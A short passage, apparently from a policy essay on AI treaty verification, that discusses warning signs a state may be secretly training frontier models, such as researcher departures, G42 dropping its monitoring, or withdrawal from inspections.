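Recruitment is harder to watch, but a few dozen departures from leading laboratories to the same country would be noticeable. It would also be noticeable if a government stopped sharing information. If G42 abandoned the monitoring it has offered Washington, or a state withdrew from inspections, outsiders would lose their best way to tell a training run from ordinary use.

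Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Mistral, for example, already owns and runs chips as part of its normal business. A sudden change would be stronger evidence, especially if a state replaced its operators and ended foreign monitoring during treaty talks.
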